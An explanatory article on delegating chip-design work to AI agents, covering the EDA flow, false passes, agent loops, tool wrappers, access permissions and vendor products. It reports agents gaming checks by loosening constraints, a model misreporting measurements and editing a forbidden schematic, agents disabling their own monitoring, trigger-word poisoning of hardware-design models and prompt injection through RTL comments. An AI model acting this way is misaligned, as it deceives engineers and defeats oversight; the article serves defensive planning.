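# AI agents running chip design tools: what engineers delegate and what they still review

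## How a chip is designed, checked and released to the factory

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design, simulate and check a chip before a factory makes it. A large chip holds billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so engineers describe what a circuit should do and EDA tools turn the description into the shapes to be made on the silicon. Until recently, a person started each tool, read its report and decided what to try next. AI agents can now do that too. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal by planning, running tools and using the results to choose its next step. It can keep going for hours or days without anyone stepping in. Which tasks engineers can delegate depends on how design teams work and on the consequences of a mistake.

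### From a written specification to a layout

Suppose a team needs a timer, one of the simplest blocks on a chip. The written specification describes a timer that counts clock cycles and raises an interrupt (a signal that makes the processor stop and respond) when the count reaches a number that software has stored in the timer. The specification also has to cover awkward cases, such as whether the count restarts if software stores a new number while the timer is running.

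The designer then writes the timer in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what a digital circuit does each clock cycle and is usually written in Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog. The timer takes a few dozen lines. Most of the RTL around it will be older or bought from other companies. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) estimates that a team writes only 20 to 30% of a typical large chip's code itself.

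The next step is simulation. A testbench is code that feeds inputs to the simulated design and checks its outputs against a reference model, a separate and trusted description of correct behaviour. For the timer, ten lines of C might be enough. In the usual arrangement, as Wong and colleagues describe it, an engineer sets the legal range of inputs, the tool generates random inputs within that range, sometimes millions of them, and a component of the testbench flags every mismatch with the reference model. Coverage measures how much of the design, or of its planned behaviour, the tests have exercised. Full line coverage means that every line of the RTL ran at least once, but not that anything checked the results.

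In formal verification, the engineer states a property, for example that the interrupt never rises before the count reaches the stored number, and the tool tries to prove mathematically that the property holds for all allowed inputs. If the property doesn't hold, the tool produces a counterexample.

Once the RTL is stable, a synthesis tool converts it into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Place-and-route tools then position the gates on the chip and wire them together. *The OpenROAD Project*, which describes an open-source set of layout tools, lists the steps in order as floorplanning, placement, building the clock tree (the network that carries the clock signal to every register) and routing.

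The layout now has real distances in it, and signals take time to cross them. Timing analysis adds up the delays along each path from one register to the next and compares the total with the deadline. The deadline comes from the timing constraints, a file in which engineers set how fast the circuit must run and which paths are exempt. Slack is the time by which a path meets its deadline (positive) or misses it (negative). Each path has to pass two tests. Data must arrive a little before the next clock edge, which is the setup requirement, and must not change too soon after an edge, which is the hold requirement:

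- setup slack = clock period + skew − longest path delay − setup time
- hold slack = shortest path delay − skew − hold time

Skew is how much later the clock edge reaches the receiving register than the sending one. Say the timer has a 10-nanosecond clock, no skew, a longest delay of 9.2 nanoseconds and a setup time of 0.1 nanoseconds. The setup slack is 0.7 nanoseconds, so the path passes. If a finished chip misses setup, its owner can often make it work by slowing the clock. But the clock period doesn't appear in the hold formula, so slowing the clock doesn't fix a hold violation, as Tiny Tapeout's *Split Flops* points out.

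The path delays depend on parasitic extraction, which calculates the unwanted resistance and capacitance that the layout's wiring adds. Silicon Sprint's course page *Module 4* shows one open-source flow that writes three versions of the result: a worst case for the setup check, a best case for the hold check and a nominal case.

Two geometric checks remain. DRC (design rule check) tests whether the layout obeys the factory's rules, such as minimum widths and spacings. LVS (layout versus schematic) tests whether the shapes in the layout form the intended circuit. The factory supplies its rules in a process design kit (PDK), along with device models and cell data. Most factories keep their PDKs confidential. When DRC reports a violation, the team fixes it or obtains a waiver, which is a recorded decision to accept it. The team then sends the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

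Analog design differs because circuits such as amplifiers and voltage references work with continuous voltages, so there is no RTL to write and usually nothing to synthesise. The engineer draws a schematic, chooses the size of each transistor and simulates the circuit with the factory's device models, repeating the run across temperatures, supply voltages and manufacturing variations. The targets are quantities such as gain, noise and power, and improving one tends to worsen another. Engineers still draw much of the layout by hand, then extract the parasitics and simulate again, because a few femtofarads of stray capacitance can spoil a circuit that worked in the earlier simulation. Analog faults can also force a chip to be manufactured again, which is expensive. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, which reports a 2022 industry survey, lists them second among the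 causes of repeat manufacturing, behind errors in digital function.

### What a pass depends on

Each of these checks compares the design with something a person or another program supplied, so a pass holds only for those inputs.

| Check | What a pass means | What the tool takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | No mismatch appeared in the tests that ran | The tests, the testbench's checks, the reference model |
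| Formal verification | The stated properties hold for all allowed inputs | The choice of properties, the limits on inputs |
| Timing analysis | Every path that the constraints cover meets its deadline | Clock speed, exempt paths, cell delays, extracted parasitics |
| DRC | The layout obeys the rule file, apart from waived violations | The rule file, the waivers |
| LVS | The layout matches the schematic or netlist | The schematic or netlist |
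| Analog simulation | The circuit meets its targets under the simulated conditions | The device models, the choice of conditions |

A tool can work correctly and still pass a faulty chip. If someone enters a 12-nanosecond clock period in the timer's constraints when the specification requires 10, a path with a delay of 11 nanoseconds will show positive slack, even though the timer will fail at the specified clock speed.

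In 2021, the company Efabless was organising shuttles, manufacturing runs on which many small designs share a wafer. Its users prepared their layouts with OpenLane, an open-source flow that chains the layout tools together. In *Instructions for verifying timing on MPW projects*, Jeff (2021) told them on the Efabless team's behalf that older versions of OpenLane could report a design as successfully completed while it still contained timing violations. More than 40 designs had correctly passed DRC, but DRC does not check timing. The companion guide, Efabless' *Checking MPW Submissions for Timing Violations* (2021), connects the fix to parasitic extraction and to detecting violations after layout. A "MET" result in a timing report is unreliable if the wire delays used to calculate the slack are wrong.

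The chips from the first shuttle had hold violations and a faulty clock tree. According to Hackaday's *Remoticon 2021 Matt Venn Helps You Make ASICs* (2022), nobody could set up the input and output pins in the normal way, so it was hard to find out whether the designs in the middle worked. Venn, one of the designers, planned to force the settings in with a separate microcontroller, and a later comment under the article, evidently Venn's, describes the chips as working "pretty well". Most commercial customers would not accept a chip in that condition. Wright (2023), in *Taping Out Open Source Silicon in Practice*, says the first five shuttles had problems before Efabless dealt with the causes by adding checklists, automation, staff and design reviews. Efabless reported working first silicon in May and June 2023.

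Engineers would call the original OpenLane result a false pass, meaning a result that is reported as passing but fails when someone else checks it properly. Jeff said the problem probably affected designs whose makers had not run a separate timing tool. Running one is a form of independent verification, which means checks by a person, program or agent that did not make the design and does not rely on its maker's report.

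Better tools reduce this problem but don't remove it, because nobody thought to write down some of the missing inputs. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes products that fail after each block has proved correct, coverage has closed and the formal properties have passed. The failures come from interactions between hardware, firmware and power behaviour that different teams had checked separately, or that no one had specified.

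### Who decides that a chip may go

Sign-off is the final set of checks on a design and the decision by named people that it may go to manufacture. Job titles differ between companies, and one person in a small team may do several jobs, but the division of labour is fairly similar.

The block designer is responsible for the RTL and for making sure it matches the specification. The verification lead decides with others when the tests are good enough to stop. The *Signoff Checklist* from Open Se Cura, an open-source chip project, requires the designer, the design and verification leads, the architects and the leads for the whole chip to review the test plan. A physical sign-off owner reviews the timing, DRC and LVS results and the list of waivers. The project lead weighs any unresolved issues against the schedule and makes the final decision.

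The factory's own requirements are narrow. GlobalFoundries' *Essential Tapeout Checklist* states that a design must pass DRC before its owner submits it, but nobody at the factory checks whether the timer counts correctly. Electronic Design's *What Does Design Rule Signoff Really Mean* mentions long discussions between factories, suppliers of ready-made blocks and their customers over which geometry violations are real and which are minor enough to accept. A blog post from Cadence, a large EDA vendor, recommends a trial delivery to the factory, partly to get waivers in place early. It also suggests that block designers swap designs to check them.

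The rules for changing a chip design get stricter as tape-out approaches. The *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions* of OpenTitan, an open-source project for security chips, allow only bug fixes to the code from "RTL freeze" onward. After "final release" even a bug fix needs a formal engineering change order (ECO), and after the "final ECO" milestone any further order delays tape-out. At the last step before manufacture, the team completes a readiness checklist and archives the exact version of the design so that others can reproduce it. OpenTitan keeps the checklist confidential by default, and according to a footnote, the archiving process "needs to be defined".

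### Why a mistake costs more than in software

The transistors in a finished chip can't be changed. Firmware can sometimes work around a fault, as Venn's microcontroller was meant to, and a company can document a minor fault and leave it in place. Otherwise the company needs a respin, which means manufacturing the chip again with the fault corrected.

The respin needs new masks, the plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. Every design needs its own set, though a fix that changes only the wiring can reuse the masks for the layers underneath. Published prices vary. Baas's lecture slides, *Photomasks*, give 2016 figures from AMD's technology chief of $2 million a set for the 28-nanometre generation of manufacturing and $8 million to $10 million for the newer 7-nanometre one. SemiAnalysis, in *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*, expected sets to approach $40 million at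 3 nanometres. The best-placed source is probably Semiconductor Engineering's round table of mask specialists, *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, where the lithographer Harry Levinson put a set for a highly complex logic chip at $10 million to $20 million. He called that tolerable next to design costs that can reach hundreds of millions. Masks take a much larger share of the budget on a cheap automotive or consumer chip.

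The delay caused by a bug in a fabricated chip can be more damaging than the cost of new masks. Fabrication takes three to four months, according to Wong and colleagues. Wright reports that the layout for one Efabless shuttle was submitted on 12 December 2022 and the wafers came back on 5 May 2023. A team that finds a bug in the returned chips has to diagnose it, repair the design, repeat the checks and then wait that long again. Wong and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs makers of AI chips billions of dollars.

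### How often the first attempt works

First-silicon success is the share of chip projects whose first manufactured version is good enough for production. The usual figures come from a survey that Siemens EDA runs with the Wilson Research Group. Harry Foster of Siemens EDA, who writes up the survey, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that the share had historically been about 30%, then fell to 24% and, in the 2024 survey, to 14%. Over the same period, the share of surveyed projects behind schedule rose from about two-thirds to 75%.

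Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports first-silicon success of 5%, down from 14.4% two years earlier. Only 320 of the survey's 604 participants worked on custom chips. The other 284 worked on FPGAs, chips that the buyer configures after manufacture. If all 320 answered the question about first-silicon success, 5% is about 16 people.

Most projects again ran behind schedule. Functional verification took an average of 49% of project time on custom chips and 51% on FPGAs, according to Verification Academy, Siemens EDA's training site. Logic and functional errors remain a major cause of respins. Participants also blamed firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. Foster warns that the data do not show that any single factor caused the decline.

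Siemens EDA sells verification tools, so it has an interest in survey results that show verification getting harder. Its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) states that the company wrote the questions and analysed the answers, while Wilson ran the survey, and that the sample excluded the customer list of Siemens EDA's account team. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the surveys from 2007 to 2022 recruited participants from industry lists, including Verification Academy's own members, and that from 2024 a sample provider supplied participants who had to meet set criteria. The 2024 report, however, still describes recruiting from industry lists.

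Some of the fall from 24% to 14% may therefore be an artefact of a change in who answered. The 14.4% and 5% figures are more comparable because both surveys recruited participants in the same way, although the 2026 group leaned heavily towards processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Most of the 2026 participants also said they already use AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but the survey cannot show whether this affected how their chips turned out.

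## How an agent runs the design tools, and what access it needs

EDA tools have long accepted typed commands as well as mouse clicks. Engineers combine the commands into scripts, mostly in a language called Tcl, and leave them to run overnight. An agent runs the tools the same way and needs no special version of them.

*ChatEDA* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2023) was an early system of this kind. A user could ask in plain English for synthesis at a given clock period, a floorplan with 70% of the core area in use, placement, a clock tree, routing and a power figure. The model split the request into subtasks, wrote a Python script that called the OpenROAD layout tools, and ran it. General-purpose models of the time often made mistakes with EDA tools, so the team fine-tuned an open model, Llama 2, on examples of requests and matching scripts. Such fine-tuning is no longer essential. In *The Era of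 Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) gave ordinary coding agents from three companies command-line access to open-source chip tools, and the agents took several analog blocks from a written specification to a checked layout.

### One turn of the loop

Yoshioka's agents wrote short programs that generated each circuit and its layout. They ran simulation, DRC, LVS and parasitic extraction in batch mode (from a script, with no window open) and got back a short text summary. They then worked out a possible cause for any failure, edited their programs and ran the tools again. Each cycle took from a few minutes to tens of minutes, and the agents went through tens to hundreds of cycles. A 2026 survey by Liu, Han and colleagues, *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, found an explicit loop of this sort in 64 of 115 agent systems, more than any other technique it counted.

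Take the timer again, with its 10-nanosecond clock. An agent has changed the RTL and rerun synthesis and layout. An invented but typical report might read:

```
run 17: timer, after routing, parasitics extracted
clock period               10.00 ns
worst setup slack          -0.35 ns   (3 paths fail)
   from count[0] to irq, path delay 10.25 ns
worst hold slack           +0.08 ns
paths without a deadline   0
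DRC violations             0
LVS                        match
full log                   run17/timing.rpt
```

The path runs from the lowest bit of the counter to the register that drives the interrupt. It takes 10.25 nanoseconds and that register needs another 0.1, so the signal arrives 0.35 nanoseconds late. The agent opens the RTL and finds that the timer adds one to the count and compares the sum with the stored number in the same cycle, so the adder's and comparator's delays add up. It hypothesizes that comparing the count already in the register would take the adder out of the path. It changes the line, repeats synthesis and a quick timing estimate, finds that the slack is now positive, and only then spends time on a new layout.

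The edit also makes the interrupt rise one cycle later. The timing report doesn't show this, but a simulation will if the reference model fixes the cycle in which the interrupt should rise, so the agent has to rerun the functional tests before it can count the iteration as a success. The agent could instead have removed the negative slack by using larger, faster gates along the path, which would add some area and power but leave the behaviour unchanged. Entering a longer clock period in the constraints would also produce a clean report, but the path would still be too slow for the original clock.

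Some layout problems are easier to see than to describe in text. Yoshioka's agents also rendered their layouts as images, with a standard instruction to look for empty area and for asymmetry between paths that should match, and to check the routes of the most sensitive wires. These images supplement extraction and simulation, which still have to supply the numbers. Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis (2026), in *LLMs in Digital EDA*, argue that language models handle complex geometry badly because it doesn't translate well into a sequence of text, and that the models have contributed to physical design mostly by writing scripts and interpreting reports.

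### Wrappers and protocols

A layout run can produce a log of many thousands of lines, but a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Teams therefore put a wrapper between the agent and the tool, a small script that starts the tool with agreed settings, waits for it to finish and returns the few figures that matter, as in the report on run 17. Yoshioka found that scripting every tool and summarising its output as text improved the agents' productivity more than any other part of the infrastructure. The agent sees only what the wrapper returns, so if the run 17 report had omitted the line about paths without a deadline, a missing timing constraint would have looked like a pass.

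The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools. A program called a server lists the operations it offers, with their inputs and outputs, and any agent that supports the protocol can call them. *MCP4EDA* (2025) applies MCP to the whole flow from RTL to layout. A host program runs the model, and separate clients each maintain a connection to one category of tool. Because the connections are separate, a crash in one tool doesn't stop the others, independent steps can run in parallel, and engineers can add a tool without changing the existing connections. According to Youngman and colleagues, MCP improves on home-made wrappers because the agent receives a labelled value instead of having to find it in a log, and because the sequence of calls also records how the design reached its current state.

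But MCP standardises only how an agent calls a tool. Liu and colleagues point out that neither MCP nor the other general protocols have a set place for what chip engineers need to know about a result: the version of the constraints, the PDK behind it, the evidence that someone accepted it, or the later files that depend on it. Report formats also vary between EDA vendors and between releases of the same tool. Liu and colleagues have proposed a five-layer protocol, still only a roadmap, that covers how agents declare which processes and tools they can handle, how they exchange messages, how they call tools, how a workflow tracks dependencies, and who may see or reuse each file. Among other things, it aims to give tool results comparable units and error categories, whichever vendor's program produced them.

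### Memory and the division of work

A job that runs for two days will outgrow the context window, and the agent then starts a new session with no memory of the old one. Youngman and colleagues call this statelessness and blame it for lost information and errors, which get worse as designs grow. The usual remedy is to keep notes. Yoshioka had the agents keep structured logs and handoff notes with each hypothesis, its outcome, the state of the design and the next step. For the timer, a useful note would say that the edit in run 18 fixed the slack but delayed the interrupt by a cycle, failed a test and had to be undone. Without it, the agent may well try the same edit again in the next session.

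Notes also need pruning, which can remove a constraint that later turns out to matter. Liu and colleagues describe summaries with verifiable links to the original files as an open research direction. They found that only 17 of the 115 systems retrieve earlier records or reference material.

Another way to keep the context small is to divide the work between agents. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses four. One plans and carries out the design steps, another runs the external checks, a third diagnoses failures and writes "repair tickets", and the last compresses the history to what the current stage needs. In one example, the planning agent split a phase-locked loop, a circuit that keeps an oscillator in step with a reference signal, into a phase detector, a filter, an oscillator and a frequency divider. The checking agent ran the result and found a transistor-level rule violation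 in the divider. The violation became a repair ticket, the planning agent corrected the code, and the new version passed the configured checks.

In larger set-ups, a coordinating agent assigns work to subagents. One of Yoshioka's agents split a layout into four blocks, fixed the pins, outline and symmetry axes of each, and gave them to four subagents to draw in parallel. The coordinator has to set these details first so that the blocks fit together. Youngman and colleagues reserve the word "orchestrator" for a coordinator that can also choose which stage to run next and send work back to an earlier one. From pooled published results on small RTL tasks, they estimate that an orchestrator costs about six times as much as simpler systems but improves verification. Most systems are still simple, and 36 of the 52 in Liu and colleagues' survey that start from an existing design file use a single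 model role.

A separate checking agent may not be independent of the agent it checks. In ChipOmni, the checker derives its acceptance criteria from the same written specification the planner uses. If both run on the same model and the specification is ambiguous, they may misread it in the same way. Yoshioka's supervising agent gave no design advice, and an independent verifier reran DRC and LVS and recalculated the headline figures from the simulator's raw output.

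### What passes from one stage to the next

An agent can finish its loop with a clean report and still deliver something that the next stage can't use. Liu and colleagues organise their survey around the point of delivery, which they call a handoff: a producer, typically an agent, makes one or more objects available to a consumer, typically an EDA tool, for the next piece of engineering work. They write the contents of a handoff as R = (Iₚ, Oₚ, Iₛ, Oₛ, Aₘ; M). For place and route, the symbols stand for:

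- Iₚ and Oₚ, the primary input and output: the netlist that goes in and the layout that comes out
- Iₛ, the supporting inputs: timing constraints, factory rules, cell libraries
- Oₛ, the supporting outputs: check results, measurements and logs, which serve as evidence
- Aₘ, the intermediate material: plans, rejected candidates, saved checkpoints
- M, the metadata: versions, origins, and which object depends on which

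The receiving stage accepts a handoff when the objects meet its requirements for format, meaning, configuration and version. Suppose an agent optimises the timer's netlist and reports that all timing passes. Before layout starts, an equivalence check formally tests whether the new netlist behaves identically to the old one. If the check fails, the layout stage must reject the netlist, however good its timing. If the check succeeds but someone revised the constraints after the agent's run, the timing report is correct only for the old constraints.

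Liu and colleagues' rule is that "Producer-side success alone does not establish consumer acceptance". The producer's pass covers only what its checks tested, on the exact files and settings of that run, and the producer may have written the checks itself. Youngman and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which 44.2% of the generated designs that passed their testbenches then failed formal equivalence checking. Today's models are stronger, but a testbench still tests only some of a design's behaviour. Acceptance by the next tool doesn't prove that a design is correct either, since a place-and-route program will also process a wrong netlist.

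The survey's counts suggest that this weakness is common in the field. Of the 115 systems in its three classes, 91 have reported results from a checker, but only five take an explicit reference, such as an existing testbench or trusted model, as an input. The counts cover only what each paper explicitly reports, so they may miss some references, but most of these systems appear to check their work without being given an independent reference for what is correct.

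### Deciding what the agent may touch

An agent that can change the constraints, the tests or the rule files can obtain a pass without fixing the design. It need not intend to cheat, because an instruction to get the slack above zero doesn't say which files are fair game. Access is therefore a set of engineering choices that the team makes before the first run. For the timer, they might look like this:

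| Item | Agent's access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timer RTL, the agent's own scripts and notes | Read and write | This is the work |
| Specification, timing constraints | Read only; the agent can propose a change | A looser deadline turns a failure into a pass |
| Tests, reference model, DRC and LVS rules | Read only, with checksums | They define what a pass means |
| Tests reserved for the final check | None | The agent could tune the design to fit them |
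| EDA tools | Through wrappers that log each command | The team can reconstruct what ran |
| Computing time and tool licences | Fixed limits | A stuck agent may rerun a job indefinitely |
| Internet | Blocked, or logged | Data can leak out and bad material can get in |
| Waivers, release folder, upload to the factory | None | Named people make these decisions |

A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing checksums before and after a run exposes tampering, provided the agent can't also edit the list of correct values. But an unchanged constraints file doesn't guarantee that the tool applied those constraints, because in most timing tools a command in the run script can also exempt a path or change a clock. The final check is safer if a person or a separate program runs it with a separate script on a clean copy of the design.

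Yoshioka confined each supervised agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, where it could read only its own working directory and the shared wrappers. The set-up logged all web access, and the supervising agent checked the tool-call logs for breaches of this isolation. Such logs should also be outside the agent's reach. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

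Limits on time and licences are partly there to keep the tools available to everyone. Companies buy a fixed number of licences for commercial EDA tools, and an agent that launches 40 simulations at once can leave the engineers with none. Time limits also help because agents are poor at deciding when to stop. Yoshioka's agents kept polishing designs that already met the specification unless they had a deadline.

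Tight permissions can waste time when a constraint is wrong, because an agent that can't change it may spend a night trying to meet an impossible target. The team has to give the agent a way to stop and ask, and decide who answers. Liu and colleagues treat this as unsettled. They call for studies of human effort in these systems and for rules on who may revise a plan, override a tool's result, accept a remaining risk or authorise an irreversible step.

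### Confidential process data and local models

Open-source PDKs such as the one Yoshioka used for the main experiments are public, so any model may read them. Commercial PDKs come with a non-disclosure agreement. A coding agent puts the files and logs it reads and the output of its commands into its context window. If the model runs in a cloud service, all of that text goes to the provider's servers. Confidential details may be sent even if the agent can't open the PDK folder, because a DRC message may quote the rule a shape broke and a simulation log may list device parameters. Under Yoshioka's agreement, the device models, rule files and libraries could not leave the university's network.

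A team can instead run a model on its own servers. *AutoEDA* (2025) combined MCP servers with locally fine-tuned models, partly for privacy. Yoshioka tested two models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and MiniMax M3, on six analog tasks in a commercial 65-nanometre process. Each task ran in a fresh sandbox with a hard time limit and checksums on the protected files.

| Task | Main checks | Kimi K3 | MiniMax M3 |
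|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a five-transistor amplifier from a table of sizes | Schematic clean; netlist and pins correct | Pass | Pass |
| Find the bias voltage for a 20-microamp current and measure the amplifier | New simulation gives the same values | Pass | Pass |
| Lay out an inverter with non-standard sizes | DRC and LVS clean | Pass | Fail |
| Repair an amplifier layout with four hidden faults | DRC and LVS clean; same number of devices | Pass | Fail |
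| Design an amplifier from a specification alone | All targets met in a separate testbench; reported values match | Pass | Fail |
| Debug a voltage regulator from its symptoms | Regulator works; few changes; causes correctly explained | Fail | Fail |

A separate program simulated and checked every result without relying on what the models reported. Yoshioka had first tested this program on correct answers, empty answers and answers with planted faults to make sure it could tell them apart. MiniMax M3 reported performance figures for its amplifier that disagreed with the program's measurements, and in one run it altered a schematic that it was forbidden to change.

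The regulator had three hidden defects. The models were told only that it failed to start, rang under light load, and sagged at low input voltage and full load. Kimi K3 ran out of time before fixing the circuit, so it's unclear whether a longer limit would have helped. The layout repair may have been easier because DRC and LVS identify specific shapes and connections. But a sagging output could come from almost anywhere in the circuit, so the agent has to design its own experiments to find the cause.

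Yoshioka concludes that local models can already do routine analog work on a confidential process, and expects them to catch up quickly on the rest. The evidence for the first claim is decent but narrow, since it comes from six small tasks, the hardest of which was a single regulator. It also can't show how far local models trail the best cloud models on this process, because the confidentiality agreement that made the test necessary also rules out testing cloud models.

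A model that runs locally can still leak the designs it was trained on. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) reviews work in which models fine-tuned on proprietary designs could reproduce them for later users. Locking the training designs (adding gates that need a secret key) reduced the leakage but made the models less useful. A company that trains a model on one customer's circuits should therefore be careful about letting another customer's team use it.

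### Tampered code and documents

Agents also read a lot of material that their own team did not write, including reused and purchased RTL, manuals, data sheets and example scripts. Any of it can introduce something harmful into the flow.

An attacker can compromise the agent's model before the agent starts work. Knechtel and colleagues describe an attack on models that developers fine-tune with public code. The attacker plants examples that link a rare word to flawed circuits. When a user's request contains that word, the model produces a worse circuit, such as a slow adder in place of a fast one, or hidden malicious circuitry. The code is valid and can pass ordinary functional tests. Timing analysis might catch the slow adder, but circuitry that activates only on one unusual input could pass both checks.

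An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in material the agent will read, such as a comment in purchased RTL or a paragraph in a data sheet. The agent then follows the instruction as though its user had written it. Knechtel and colleagues call this a fundamental weakness in agent architecture. A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and has no reliable way to separate them. Youngman and colleagues cite reported success rates above 90% for attacks on AI-assisted chip design, and detection rates of 25 to 35%.

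With detection that poor, permissions matter more than filters. An agent that has accepted a hostile instruction still can't upload a PDK from a sandbox without internet access, or loosen a rule file that it can only read. Teams can also record the origin and checksum of each outside file, and use an agent without access to the tools or the design to extract the facts from unfamiliar documents. If a block was only supposed to get smaller or faster, an equivalence check against a trusted version will expose a hidden change. New code has no earlier version to compare with, so the team depends on properties and tests that someone else wrote.

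An agent can also make mistakes by following genuine documents. A manual for last year's release, or an example script for a different process, may contain commands that run without an error but do the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues note that systems that look up manuals before writing scripts don't confirm that every passage they retrieve applies to the tool, PDK and library in use. A team can reduce this risk by giving the agent a fixed set of documents that match the installed versions, and updating them when the tools change.

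## Choosing which tasks to hand over

Most verification teams use AI for some of their work, but few use it throughout. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) covers the same 604 participants as the survey that produced the 5% figure for first-silicon success. Of these participants, 82.8% used AI beyond evaluation or pilot projects, but only 9.0% called it broadly integrated across their verification flow. The leading uses were debugging and root-cause analysis, testbench and test generation, and coverage modelling and analysis. Participants most often named higher productivity and faster debugging as the benefits. The main barriers, which did not include cost, were integration with existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and trust or explainability.

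The 82.8% includes much more than agents. The survey's definition of AI included established machine-learning and optimisation methods, so a team whose simulator learns which random tests to run and a team that leaves an agent working all night could both answer yes. The published findings also describe what teams do rather than what engineers would choose to delegate. A survey that asked chip engineers what they would delegate would be better evidence, but none seems to be available.

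General surveys of engineers are a weak substitute for data on chip designers. *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI* (Buntz, 2026) reports on a survey of 403 engineers and engineering students in the United States. Among the 347 who used AI, 88.8% trusted its results only with verification, and 52.4% usually checked them with a quick calculation by hand. But the sample covered engineering in general and included students, most of the tools respondents named were chatbots, and nobody can check a netlist of a million gates by hand.

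At a panel that Siemens moderated in India, engineers from Nvidia, Google, NXP, onsemi and Axiro all said they were using agents, mainly for repetitive and time-consuming work, according to Siemens' *Is Agentic IC Design the Next Big Thing?* (2025). In AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* (2026), Alex Starr, who leads applied AI at the chipmaker, describes using agents to sort test failures. A regression (a rerun of the whole test suite after a change) can involve millions of simulations and leave thousands of failures. Engineers used to do much of the sorting by hand, but agents can now group similar failures, so the team gets through more of them in the same time. Starr also mentions timing closure, the repeated adjustments that get every signal path to meet its deadline. Both jobs are tedious, and an engineer can check the results by rerunning a test or a timing analysis.

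### What the vendors offer to take over

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the three largest EDA vendors, offer agents for a much wider range of work. Synopsys's agents, called AgentEngineer, run on its Autopilot platform, which provides memory, access controls and coordination. Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents* carries the launch announcement of 28 September 2026. Downing (2026) counts seven specialised agents in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* and expects general availability by the end of the year. Cadence's *Reimagining Chip Design* (2026) describes three "super agents" and a fourth program, AgentStack, that coordinates them. Siemens has the Fuse EDA AI Agent for the whole flow and the Questa One Agentic Toolkit for RTL and verification.

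| Product | Work it offers to take over | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys Verification AgentEngineer | RTL, test plans, testbenches, coverage, debugging | General availability due by end of 2026 |
| Synopsys Implementation AgentEngineer | Floorplanning, placement, routing, timing and design-rule repair | General availability due by end of 2026 |
| Cadence ChipStack | RTL, testbenches, debugging | Available to customers, April 2026 |
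| Cadence InnoStack | Synthesis, place and route, sign-off analysis, late changes | With development partners, April 2026 |
| Cadence ViraStack | Analog schematics, testbenches, optimisation, moving designs to a new process | With development partners, April 2026 |
| Siemens Questa One Agentic Toolkit | RTL, code checks, verification plans, debugging | Early access, February 2026 |
| Siemens Fuse EDA AI Agent | Coordinating tools from RTL to physical sign-off and circuit boards | Launched March 2026 |

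Cadence's InnoStack agents look for better layouts partly by "tuning constraints". If that includes timing constraints, an agent can change the timing requirements it is supposed to meet, so a buyer should ask which constraints Cadence means before setting permissions. Cadence also gives its agents a "Mental Model", a graph of facts drawn from the specification, diagrams and existing design data, and calls it a source of ground truth. If the graph contains a misreading of the specification, every agent that relies on it will repeat the mistake.

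Siemens (2026) is more explicit about what engineers review when they use the Questa toolkit. It describes one agent that runs lint, a check of RTL for coding errors and poor style, and another that checks clock-domain crossings, where a signal passes between circuits that run on different clocks. The designer reviews the results of both and can accept fixes or waivers that the AI proposes. A third agent drafts verification plans, and engineers approve each step.

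### Autonomy levels

Synopsys grades its agents on a scale from L1 to L5, which its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, likens to the levels used for driver-assistance systems in cars. Krishnamoorthy (2025), in *How AI is Supercharging Chip Design Workflows*, defines them roughly as follows:

- L1: an assistant writes scripts and design files.
- L2: an agent carries out work in one area of the flow.
- L3: several agents coordinate across the flow.
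- L4: the agents also assess the quality of the results and adjust the steps, the settings and "even input files" to improve them.
- L5: the engineer enters a product specification and the agents create an entire subsystem, making the high-level decisions themselves.

The scale grades how much the agents do without instruction, and none of the levels sets a maximum error rate. L4 also lets agents edit input files, which include constraints and tests, and those edits can produce false passes. A team could buy an L4 system and still lock those files. Ghazi (2025) writes in *How AgentEngineer™ Technology Will Transform Engineering Workflows* that at L5 engineers would move from making decisions to validating them at set checkpoints, and would always stay in the loop.

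The vendors don't apply the labels consistently. In March 2026 Synopsys demonstrated what it called the first L4 workflow for design and verification, while L5 was still at an "early pathfinding stage", as Nenni (2026) reports in *Agentic AI and the Future of Engineering*. By June, Cadence (2026) had announced "Level-5 autonomy" for ChipStack, with early access planned for the second half of the year. Cadence's version works independently through specification, RTL, simulation and debugging, and lets engineers inspect and guide it. The label doesn't establish that it is a level ahead of Synopsys's product. Burke (2026), in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, observes that hardware engineers treat such labels as marketing until proven. Burke is an analyst at Futurum, which discloses that it does business with many technology companies, including some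 in the article.

### What "up to 50X" is compared with

Synopsys (2026) announced a verification agent in July that it says delivers validated RTL up to 50 times faster, with 20% more coverage. A footnote gives the baseline as "traditional verification workflows not powered by AgentEngineer technology". The announcement doesn't specify the design, team size or number of trials, or make clear whether the time includes engineers' review of the result. Customers were still evaluating the agent at the time.

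Four months earlier, Synopsys (2026) claimed much smaller gains for its L4 workflow, 2X for customers already using it and as much as 5X in select cases. That workflow writes RTL and unit testbenches and then runs verification, work that takes a team four to six months on a large chip by traditional methods. The two announcements cover different work, so they don't conflict, but 2X is probably the safer number to plan with.

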